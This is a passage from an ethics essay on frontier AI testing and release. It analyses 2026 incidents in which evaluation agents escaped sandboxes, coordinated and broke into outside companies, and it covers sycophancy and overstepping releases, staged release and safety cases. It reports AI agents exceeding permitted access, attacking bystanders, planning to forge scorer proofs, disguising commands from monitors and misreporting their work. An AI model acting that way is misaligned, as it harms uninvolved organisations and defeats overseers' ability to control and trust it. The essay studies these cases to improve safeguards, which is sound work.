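In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Two of the models went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

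OpenAI said in its August 2026 technical report that the tests were meant to measure the models' underlying ability so that it could design safeguards before release. That purpose explains the test of GPT-5.6 Sol better than the test of the research model, which only a few staff used and OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI turned off its classifiers and ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents could still fetch software packages from a shared internal service, and they had been misusing that service for two months before the break-in.

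| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Got onto the internet during training and left each other messages | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service during an ExploitGym run | Staff traced an alert to the run and advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and revoked the agents' credentials |
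| 7 July | | Hacking tests resumed |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led staff to the link with Hugging Face, and they stopped the test |

OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI says they were looking online for solutions to their tasks, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

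The agents ran their own code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's production system. They took credentials, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used login details that people had accidentally exposed online, and broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company. None of these people or companies had anything to do with the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had already told law enforcement but didn't know who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI didn't work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

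### Anthropic's three cases, and a fourth

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have got online. Six of those runs led to break-ins at three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

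The purpose was again to measure hacking ability before release, although one of the models was a research prototype that Anthropic didn't plan to release. In each exercise, the model had to break into a machine belonging to a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a testing contractor, built the environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

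| Model | What went wrong | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Accidentally cut off its own target, tried to quit and couldn't | Took administrator control of a third party's machine and read one person's private information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for the fictional one with nearly the same name | Took credentials, downloaded user records and deleted an account |
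| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package on a public site | The package ran on 15 systems, and the model used one security firm's credentials to enter its database |
| Internal research model | Lost its target and scanned about 9,000 others | Broke into one organisation and downloaded files |

Anthropic ran these tests on machines with no access to its sensitive systems or its customers' data. This precaution protected Anthropic, but not people on the internet. The models also kept their ordinary safety training. Neither company checked every route to the internet before the tests began or watched the logs as the models worked. Anthropic lists both steps among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

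Anthropic had some warning about its models' conduct, but nobody had noticed any warning about the connection. Anthropic had already published milder examples of recklessness, such as Mythos Preview searching a computer for users' credentials. The January run was a much better warning, because that model got out by the same route that the research prototype later used, but nobody read the transcript until August.

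Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the break-ins when Anthropic first contacted them. US Representative Casar's office noted in a follow-up letter that the earliest case then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January case went undetected for about seven months.

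Meta and Google had related cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* recalls its summer reporting of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor" and calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than separate model failures. A shared contractor can repeat one mistake at several companies. But Anthropic chose the contractor, supplied the unreleased models and wrongly told the models in its instructions that they were offline, so it can't pass the responsibility on to the contractor. To its credit, Anthropic says it is treating the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

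### Did the purpose require the risk?

Measuring a model's hacking ability before release is a good purpose, since the company can use the result to decide which safeguards the model gets and who may use it. The purpose is weaker for the two research prototypes. Testing them might still have shown whether the company's own staff could use them safely, or what the next public model would be able to do. But there was no launch to prepare for, so a delay of some weeks would have mattered less.

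Anthropic's tests fail the necessity condition because nobody wanted the open connection and the exercises were supposed to work without it. In Lazar's notation, the tests were an [11, 10] when a [10, 10] was available, since the connection added risk to bystanders and averted nothing.

Lazar, however, judges by the evidence available at the time, and Anthropic believed that the environment was sealed. That isn't a good answer here, because the opening wasn't hard to find. A tester could have looked for it by trying to reach an outside address from each machine in the exercise, including the machines that the model was supposed to attack, which is where the research prototype got out. Evidence that a company could get with so little effort, before a test that might run for a day or more, should count as available. If Anthropic had made the check and missed something obscure, the verdict would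 be different.

OpenAI's agents had a use for the package service, because a test of hacking ability is less informative if the model can't install ordinary tools. But the agents didn't all have to share one service that could fetch things from outside. OpenAI could have loaded the packages in advance or given each group of agents a separate copy. After the attack, it removed the service from the research environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections. Making these changes in June would have taken engineers some time, but the result of the test would have been much the same.

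### Runs that could no longer succeed

A good part of the harm came after the testers could learn nothing more about hacking ability from the runs. The research prototype at Anthropic lost its target because the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours, and the early Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable. Each model attacked somebody else after it could no longer finish its exercise.

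ExploitGym had a similar defect. Its 898 tasks include 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved, and the benchmark's creators say some tasks may be impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks its agents discussed in their messages came from this unsolved group. An agent with an impossible task had nothing left to try except cheating.

For the other tasks, the prospect of success was reasonable but not as good as it looked. METR had already caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in June, so OpenAI had reason to decide beforehand how it would score cheats. The agents worked out within hours how to forge the proof of a successful attack. They didn't submit forgeries because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the proof. METR's understanding is that the scorer made no such check. If so, the agents could have submitted forged answers and left OpenAI with a benchmark score that meant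 very little.

### Was the harm proportionate?

The companies do better on proportionality, which compares the tests with running no tests at all. Six known harmful runs in 141,006 is a rate of about one in 23,500. The first search missed some transcripts, so the real rate is uncertain, but a single run was very unlikely to hurt anyone. If the programme helped Anthropic stop criminals from using Mythos 5 to hack hospitals, the benefit could easily have exceeded the harm to four or five organisations, even if we give harm to bystanders generous extra weight.

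That doesn't rescue the tests, because almost all of the benefit was available without the harm.

The test that led to the Hugging Face attack is harder to call proportionate. The agents had far more access and were working together. One of them changed a private code repository and opened a request to merge changes, which somebody closed before anything reached users. Hugging Face distributes models and data to very many developers, so a worse outcome could have spread widely. If OpenAI had known on 7 July that there was, say, a one in three chance of such an attack, what it would learn about a prototype it didn't plan to release could not have justified the test.

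None of the victims had given permission, and under the rule that professional security testers follow, that alone would make the tests unjustified. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but that gave it no right to attack the company. A contractor that invents a name can prevent mistakes like Opus 4.7's by checking that nobody already owns that name.

### Cheaper precautions

Some safeguards would have ruined the tests. Anthropic's misuse classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely, but within the first few pages of text, because the exercise itself is a request to hack something, so it was reasonable to switch them off. Other precautions would have preserved nearly all of the information from the tests.

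| Precaution | Evidence that it would have helped | What the test would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every machine for a route to the internet | Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened in an isolated environment | Nothing |
| Monitoring the agents' written reasoning and alerting staff | OpenAI says that its present monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in | Very little, apart from staff time spent on false alarms |
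| Giving the model a working way to give up | With one, Anthropic's research prototype quit in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone | A few hard tasks that a model abandons too early |
| Setting aside tasks that no model has solved | 93% of the tasks in the agents' messages were of this kind | The chance to see a model solve one for the first time |
| Using the instructions that customers' agents get | In OpenAI's tests, attacks on infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 | Unclear, since the model might also score lower |

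These figures come from tests the companies ran themselves after the event, when they knew what to look for, and OpenAI calls some of its results preliminary. The monitor is still a convincing example, because OpenAI already used an earlier version on its internal coding agents but hadn't extended it to most research runs.

A monitor also needs reliable records. METR found that agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both could be true, but a sensible tester would also watch the network traffic, which doesn't depend on an agent's own account of what it did.

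A working exit is perhaps the easiest item on the list to provide. The early Opus 4.6 identified that its task had become impossible and used the command for ending it, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the run going. It tried to give up seven more times. A model that tries to stop and can't is an avoidable danger, and repairing the command would have taken nothing away from the test.

Telling the model which systems it may attack also takes little effort, and in July Anthropic thought a clear statement would probably have prevented the problem. In its later experiments, though, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of the limits immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. These runs lasted hundreds or thousands of actions, so a sentence at the beginning may have had little effect by the end. Such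 a statement is worth including, but it is not a reliable substitute for a closed network.

### Whether to start, and whether to carry on

Both companies were right to run hacking tests. Releasing a strong model without knowing whether it can break into a company exposes many more people to risk than a well-sealed test does. The case for testing the prototypes is weaker, but they were in use inside the companies and could have done harm there too.

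Anthropic was wrong from the start to run the tests with those precautions, because it relied on isolation that nobody had checked. OpenAI had a better excuse at first, since it had blocked direct access and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the package service. That excuse no longer held from late May, once staff had seen agents on the internet, where they weren't supposed to be.

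OpenAI's worst decision was to resume the tests on 7 July. On 27 June, the responders had seen agents using the package service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. By 5 July, staff knew agents had taken control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and blocked some kinds of request before resuming the tests, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

Suppose that waiting two more weeks to seal the environment would have done 1 unit of harm by delaying better safeguards, and that an escape would do 20 units after weighting for bystanders. With these invented numbers, OpenAI should have resumed only if the chance of an escape was below 1 in 20. In the previous six weeks, agents had got through the service once and taken it over once, using a different flaw each time. Nobody could reasonably have been 95% sure that there wasn't a third flaw.

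OpenAI says that with hindsight some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes a failure to act on several warnings. The June alert does look clearer in hindsight than it was at the time, since an on-call engineer who sees odd traffic during a test of hacking ability may well think it is part of the test. The 5 July discovery, however, was a clear warning even without hindsight. The problem seems to have been that the people who knew about the messages weren't in charge of the response, and those in charge hadn't grasped that the agents were cooperating.

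Almost everything known about the decision to resume comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their terms excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's handling of the affair. They spent six days on site, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say they stand by their conclusions, but admit that wanting companies to invite outsiders in again affected some of their judgement calls. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and thinks these could take weeks or months. Such investigations could usefully start with the decision to resume.

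Anthropic never faced the same choice, because it didn't know that anything was wrong. It stopped all of its hacking tests the same day it found transcripts in which a model might have got online. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company later paused some training as well and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic's fault was failing to look for problems, which is less serious than seeing a danger and going ahead, but that difference did not reduce the harm to the organisations that lost data.

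### The companies' defence

Neither company wanted to hurt anybody. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. His colleague Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The companies' good intentions make it unfair to treat these tests like an attack by criminals, but they don't answer the complaint that the companies took too little care. No one accuses them of deliberately targeting Hugging Face or the others.

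They also have a fair point about novelty. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, and few security teams in early 2026 were planning for test subjects that would cooperate. This is a good reason not to blame OpenAI for failing to predict that 700 agents would work together. But OpenAI needed only to predict that an agent might get online and misuse what it found there, which agents had already done.

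The companies deserve more credit for their disclosure. OpenAI published a detailed account that included warnings it had missed, and gave METR more than a thousand transcripts. Anthropic found its cases by searching for them, and told organisations that might otherwise never have known. It also corrected itself, even though this made it look worse. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values or conduct, and was reassured that its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real. In September, it withdrew most of that assessment. When researchers replayed the moment at which that model had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

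A company that discloses quickly limits the damage and helps others avoid the same mistake. But disclosure doesn't justify the original test, just as calling an ambulance doesn't excuse a driver's speeding. Still, regulators should avoid punishing disclosure so heavily that other companies decide not to look for problems in their own tests.

### Can a discovery justify the test afterwards?

The incidents revealed important faults. OpenAI learned that its models had cheated more as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Anthropic had prepared exercises that taught models to accept failure on impossible tasks, but left them out of Mythos 5's training, partly because staff found the version without them more usable. It now calls the omission a mistake and has expanded the exercises. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that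 the Hugging Face attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get".

The incidents may do more good than harm if those lessons prevent a much worse attack. That wouldn't show the tests were justified, because nobody ran ExploitGym to find out whether agents would attack Hugging Face.

A defender could reply that surprises are a foreseeable benefit. Testers don't know what they will discover, but they know from experience that tests of new models usually reveal something, so they may count the expected value of those findings in advance. This argument seems right, though incomplete, and it gives one reason to test widely.

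But a closed test produces surprises too. The agents' messages, their cheating and their attempts to fool the scorer all happened on OpenAI's own machines, and OpenAI could have studied them in June without harming anyone else. Anthropic has since reproduced much of Mythos 5's behaviour in simulation. The break-ins mainly added proof that the agents could defeat a real company's defences, and the alarm that followed. That proof has some value, since no imitation network would have been as convincing, but it would have to be very valuable to justify testing on a company that hadn't agreed to it.

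The expected value of a surprise also depends on someone noticing it. OpenAI learned what its agents had done to Hugging Face partly because Hugging Face had caught them, and Anthropic looked for incidents in its own tests only because OpenAI had disclosed this one. Neither company had set up its tests so that such a discovery was likely. Anthropic had a transcript of the first of its four cases in January. If someone had read it then, the company could have closed the route to the internet before the other three organisations lost anything.

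## Does early release teach enough to justify its risks?

A developer that releases a model early also expects to learn from problems it did not predict. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable models and using what goes wrong with each one to make the next one safer. If this works, accepting some harm to early users and bystanders might prevent much more harm later.

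### OpenAI's case for learning by release

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020. About two years later, it wrote that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, and that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in early 2025, explains that the company used to expect AGI to arrive in a single jump. It practised for that moment by treating weak models with great caution, and at first held back GPT-2 for this reason. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of models, each with lessons for the next, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

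OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) applies the argument to the internal model that posted benchmark results publicly, which OpenAI had designed to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's existing tests, which suited models that did shorter tasks, missed some of this model's faults. For example, each step could look acceptable when the whole sequence was not. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so testing has to be combined with limited, closely watched use.

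Sam Altman went further in November 2026, defending iterative deployment as the only known way to make the technology safe, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalled that the company had once discussed keeping its systems away from the real world until they were finished, and said this would have been far more frightening. Brockman is probably right, but hardly anyone proposes waiting that long. A developer can test a model in a closed environment and then with a few dozen people before releasing it.

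### Learning and adapting

OpenAI argues that real use reveals faults that no one foresees in the laboratory, and that society copes better with many small changes than with one big one. These claims need different evidence because only the first is about gaining information.

The argument that early release is justified by what it teaches is weaker if a safer alternative would teach the developer the same things. OpenAI's example suggests this often happens. OpenAI never released the long-running model to the public, and the model posted the benchmark results during an internal evaluation, after finding a way out of its sandbox. Earlier models had not found a way out and had given up. OpenAI learned about this persistence from a test in a sandbox the model could escape, but an equally long test in a secure sandbox could have shown the same thing. Some faults may be discoverable only through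 exposure to the real world, but that exposure can be much smaller than a public launch.

Some of the surprises also come from a lack of preparation. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, methods for anticipating the misuse of frontier models are immature, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A company that hasn't made such a list will learn a lot from release, including things it could easily have worked out beforehand.

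Closed tests are a weaker substitute for release when the aim is to help society adapt, because people can't adapt to a model they have never heard of. Schools change how they set homework once pupils have a chatbot, and companies repair their software once they see what a model can do to it. This supports releasing models in small steps with enough time between them, but not early release in itself. A company that launches a slightly better model every month leaves schools and hospitals very little time to adjust to each one. Some adaptation can begin before release if the developer publishes its test results or demonstrates the model to the people who will have to deal with it.

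Altman also argues that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits of AI far outweigh them, as Revell (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*. This may show that release is proportionate, but it doesn't show that release is necessary, because most of the same benefits would still arrive after a slower trial.

People also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, criticised the 2025 statement because he thought it tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under that standard, uncertainty favours release, which helps a developer whose case for early release is that it can't know the dangers beforehand.

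### Van de Poel's conditions

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel agrees that some effects of a technology appear only when people use it. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he calls a technology experimental if there is so little experience of using it that nobody can easily judge its risks and benefits. Introducing it is then an experiment on society, whether or not the company sees it that way. He therefore asks when such an experiment is acceptable, and gives sixteen conditions based on the principles of medical ethics. Five of them matter most here:

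- There are no other reasonable means of gaining the knowledge.
- Somebody monitors the effects and the risks.
- Those in charge are able and willing to change or stop the experiment.
- They contain the risks as far as is reasonably possible.
- They scale up gradually, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more along the way.

The condition about other means is close to Lazar's necessity condition, and the word "reasonable" leaves room to consider how long the other means would take. The remaining four apply while the release is under way, and the ethics of defence mostly lacks conditions of this kind. Self-defence is usually over in seconds, but a release goes on for months, so a developer can be justified in starting it and stop being justified later. If the monitoring breaks down in the third month, the original reasons no longer justify continuing the release.

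The conditions can also conflict. A release to 50 trusted users contains the risk well but may teach little about the other 50 million users. Van de Poel's remaining conditions include informing the people affected, letting them withdraw and getting approval from a democratically legitimate body. AI releases rarely meet any of these for bystanders, which is a reason to be stricter about the five listed conditions.

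### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how it had passed the company's checks before release.

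The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

Before the launch, results looked good both in offline tests, which involve no real users, and in a trial that gave the new version to a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it on the strength of the favourable results. It later called this the wrong decision.

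Offline tests could very probably have caught the fault. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured it. It could have given both versions a few hundred terrible plans, such as quitting a job to start a business with no possible customers, and counted how many replies from each version called the plan brilliant. That would have taken days at most and put nobody at risk. The release therefore fails van de Poel's condition that there be no other reasonable way to get the knowledge.

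The small trial with real users is more of a problem for the claim that developers learn from release, because it was itself a small release and its results were misleading. OpenAI measured whether people liked the new version, and people often like being flattered. Ratings from real users had already helped cause the problem, and the trial then seemed to show that there wasn't one. Developers can learn from release only if they measure the right thing, and if they know what that is, they can often measure it in the laboratory.

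Even without hindsight, the testers' doubts justified another week of testing. A large model has thousands of possible faults, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would never launch anything, but OpenAI had very little to lose by waiting. The previous version worked well enough for OpenAI to go back to it, so another week would only have delayed a modest improvement. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, some of them for advice about their health or marriages, so even a small chance that the testers were right meant a risk to many people.

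OpenAI did better at stopping the release. It noticed the problem within days, and returning to the old version took about 24 hours. It also promised to let behavioural faults block a launch, to test for flattery and to give more weight to testers' impressions. These lessons are useful, but OpenAI could have learned the most important one from its testers before the release.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

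Anthropic relied mainly on adaptation when it released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners in April 2026. The model was so good at hacking that the partners could use it to find weaknesses in important software and fix them before attackers had anything comparable.

Anthropic could have kept the model private and searched for the weaknesses itself. That would have exposed fewer people to misuse, but it would probably also have protected fewer, because outsiders often can't see a company's code and only the company can repair its own systems. Giving defenders access seems to have been a reasonable way to get the weaknesses fixed, with no close substitute.

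The release is also fairly easy to contain and stop. Anthropic kept the weights, so it could cut off a partner that misused the model, and a small group is easier to watch than the public. But a partner's employee might still sell what the model finds, and attackers can use a published patch to learn where to look in any system that hasn't installed it.

In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but gives his own views, describes a wave of disclosures of critical flaws that frontier AI systems had found in the internet's core infrastructure. Some people call it "Black October". Finding a flaw protects a system only once the repair is installed. A large bank may install it the same day, but a clinic with one part-time technician may take months, and the disclosure makes the clinic less safe until then. So counting the systems repaired before attackers could use the flaw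 would measure success better than counting the flaws found.

This kind of release has since become common. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all now reserve their strongest hacking configurations for vetted users. The companies choose those users themselves, and the clinics in the earlier example will not be among them. Any benefit to them depends on whether their suppliers have access and how quickly the repairs reach the clinics.

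### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI discovered serious faults in GPT-6.1 Astra without releasing it. In late September, it shelved the launch planned for October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, though OpenAI hasn't said publicly which ones.

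The faults may be connected to an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. Customers might well have liked the model at first because it got more done, just as users had liked the flattering GPT-4o.

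Releasing the model would have taught OpenAI more, such as how often customers notice when the model misreports its work. But OpenAI didn't need to know that to decide whether to release it. OpenAI already knew that the model overstepped and misreported more than the one it would replace, and nothing it learned from customers was likely to make that acceptable. OpenAI can study how people respond by recruiting testers and telling them about the fault.

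OpenAI could fairly reply that earlier releases may have helped it write the tests. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that when it improved a model's results on tests based on real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use. It isn't public how much OpenAI drew on such incidents to write the tests for GPT-6.1 Astra, but it would be surprising if it didn't use them at all. If it did, the argument for learning through release gets weaker as the tests improve, because OpenAI no longer has to learn about a fault from its users once it can test for it. New abilities bring new faults, so developers will always have something to learn from release, but they can't keep citing the lessons of 2020 as a reason to release the next model early.

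The decision also reveals only the faults that the tests caught. GPT-6.1 Astra may have had others that would have appeared only in use, which would be a reason for a small trial once the known faults were fixed.

### What a developer can take back

Van de Poel's conditions on monitoring and stopping depend heavily on how the developer releases the model.

| Form of release | Can the developer see what people do with the model? | Can it stop further use? |
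|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes, if it monitors every system the model runs on | Yes |
| Hosted, for selected partners | Mostly | Yes, by closing their accounts |
| Hosted, for the public | Partly, because there are so many users and they have a right to privacy | Yes, though people who rely on the model lose it |
| Published weights | No | No, once somebody has copied them |

To stop a model, a developer must first notice that something is wrong. In its November 2026 account of its safeguards, OpenAI says it can now halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. That is impressive, but a faster switch would have made little difference to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI noticed only about a week later. OpenAI has also shown some willingness to stop, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after another escape in September.

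Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what it has already done. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its results publicly, staff quickly closed the post, but others in the same contest had already read it, and six later record entries cite it. Nobody was hurt, since the post described a better way to train a small language model, but closing it quickly would have been just as ineffective if it had described a way to attack hospital networks.

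Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how the model is used or stop that use. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. OpenAI says that before sharing weights, a developer should consider how a malicious person could feasibly modify the model. A year of hosting a model without trouble is therefore weaker evidence that its weights are safe to publish than it appears, because it only shows how the model behaves with its safeguards on and its developer monitoring it.

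Publishing a model's weights also makes what the developer learns from the release less useful. A developer that discovers its hosted model is helping criminals can withdraw it, but it can't recall weights that have already been copied to thousands of computers. The discovery can then inform only other decisions, such as how to defend against the model or whether to publish the next one.

Researchers can study an open model without asking its developer for permission, and they may find faults that the developer missed or would rather not discuss. For a weak model, these benefits can easily outweigh the risk. If a model can break into hospital computer systems, its developer could get much of the same benefit by giving independent researchers full access to the model on the developer's own machines. The developer could still publish the model later, whereas it could not recall a model it had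 already published.

### Failures that nobody learns from

All of this assumes that people survive each failure and can correct it. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that frontier AI may not allow this. Engineers know before they build a bridge that its collapse won't kill a billion people, but the developers of a frontier model don't know the limit of the damage it could do. The paper is part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series, though the views are their own. All three believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence at the present level of understanding, but their argument about failure doesn't depend on that belief.

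Collman and his co-authors also complain that AI companies rely on somebody noticing a specific problem before it's too late. In more mature industries, engineers assume they have missed something important and add a safety margin to allow for it. Collman and his co-authors want AI developers to estimate the total risk, including from dangers nobody has thought of, and to stop when that risk exceeds the expected benefits.

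Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two longtime critics of environmentalists who predict catastrophe, is also sceptical of predictions of AI catastrophe. It argues that new risks usually look much like old ones, that the remedies are closer to hand than people suppose, and that anyone who predicts a catastrophe should spell out how it would happen. It accepts that AI agents can do terrible damage without being conscious or having motives of their own.

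It is reasonable to ask how, specifically, a model could cause a disaster, and for many models there is no plausible way. The GPT-4o update could have harmed many people, but OpenAI would still have been able to withdraw it. But failing to think of a way is weak evidence that none exists. Hardly anyone had thought of the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

A long record of survivable failures also isn't very reassuring if the models keep getting stronger. Altman seems to accept some of this. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that he said in November it would be very bad if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years as they had the last four.

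### When staged release keeps failures small

A developer doesn't have to expose everyone at once. OpenAI, for example, first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Suppose a model has a fault that seriously harms one user in 10,000 during the first week. If the developer releases the model to 10 million people, the fault will harm about 1,000 of them. If the developer starts with 30,000 people, the expected number harmed is three, with a 95% chance of at least one case. If the developer then recognises the problem and stops, it will have learned about the fault after harm to about three people instead of 1,000.

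However, the first stage must not be too small. With 1,000 users, the developer has only about a 10% chance of seeing a single case, so it would probably find nothing and go on to the next stage. The developer also has to recognise the cases. If it spots only one in ten, it needs 300,000 users to have the same 95% chance, and about 30 people will be harmed. Good monitoring therefore lets the developer learn about the problem with fewer people harmed.

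Staged release works well for faults like this one, which appear quickly, affect early users in the same way as later ones and harm people one at a time. It works much less well when harm develops slowly. If people gradually come to depend on a chatbot and the damage shows after six months, a two-week trial will miss it however many users take part. Staged release is also bad at revealing misuse, since criminals are seldom among the vetted organisations that get a model first.

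The reply fails almost completely when a single use could cause a catastrophe. Suppose that each user has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing one. Among 10 million users, the chance that it happens is about 9.5%. Among the first 30,000, it is only 0.03%, so the first stage is fairly safe. But the developer will see nothing go wrong 99.97% of the time, even though the model is far too dangerous to release widely. The quiet first stage has taught it practically nothing, and the full risk is waiting in the next one. (A developer that repeats this with every new model also lets the risk accumulate.)

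Staged release would fail for a similar reason if a model behaved well until it had enough power or access to achieve its goals. The early stages would look reassuring because the model didn't yet have that power or access.

Releasing a model in stages also can't contain harm that begins before the first release. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, involved no customers. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* observed that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. To contain such harm, a developer would have to start the stages during development, by limiting what a model can reach in training and which employees can use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

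When a small trial can't safely reveal a harm, developers need evidence of safety before release. They can present it as a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The developer has to start by assuming that the system is unsafe, so they can't justify release just because no one has found a danger. In the paper's example, a developer has to show that the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below 1 in 10 million. No small trial could establish that by counting accidents, so the argument would have to rest on what the model is unable to do or on safeguards shown to work.

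OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, accepts part of this. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, although it describes full safety cases as a goal. This is in some tension with Altman's remark two months later that deployment is the only known way to make AI safe.

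Safety cases also have weaknesses. Buhl and her co-authors report that critics think they give false assurance, that there is little empirical evidence that they work, and that nobody yet knows how to make a reliable one for much more dangerous systems. When a safety case can't settle whether a model is safe, releasing it to see what happens can be sensible if the concern is a fault like flattery, the first stage is small and somebody is watching. But if the developer can't rule out a failure that it could neither stop nor repair, the lack of a convincing argument is a reason to keep the model in a closed environment.

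## When do rivals or the cost of waiting justify going faster?

Keeping a model in a closed environment slows its developer down, and the delay can also harm people in three ways. They get the model's benefits later, faults and attackers keep doing harm that an earlier result would have prevented, and a less careful company may get ahead. Developers tend to treat these harms as one. A developer that complains about delay should say which it means, because a three-month wait can do a lot of harm in one way and none in the other two.

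### Benefits that arrive later

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the boldest case that waiting does harm. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people, and he expects it to cure diseases and reverse ageing if its launch goes well. Meanwhile, about 170,000 people die every day. He therefore compares building it to heart surgery that may kill a patient who would die without it.

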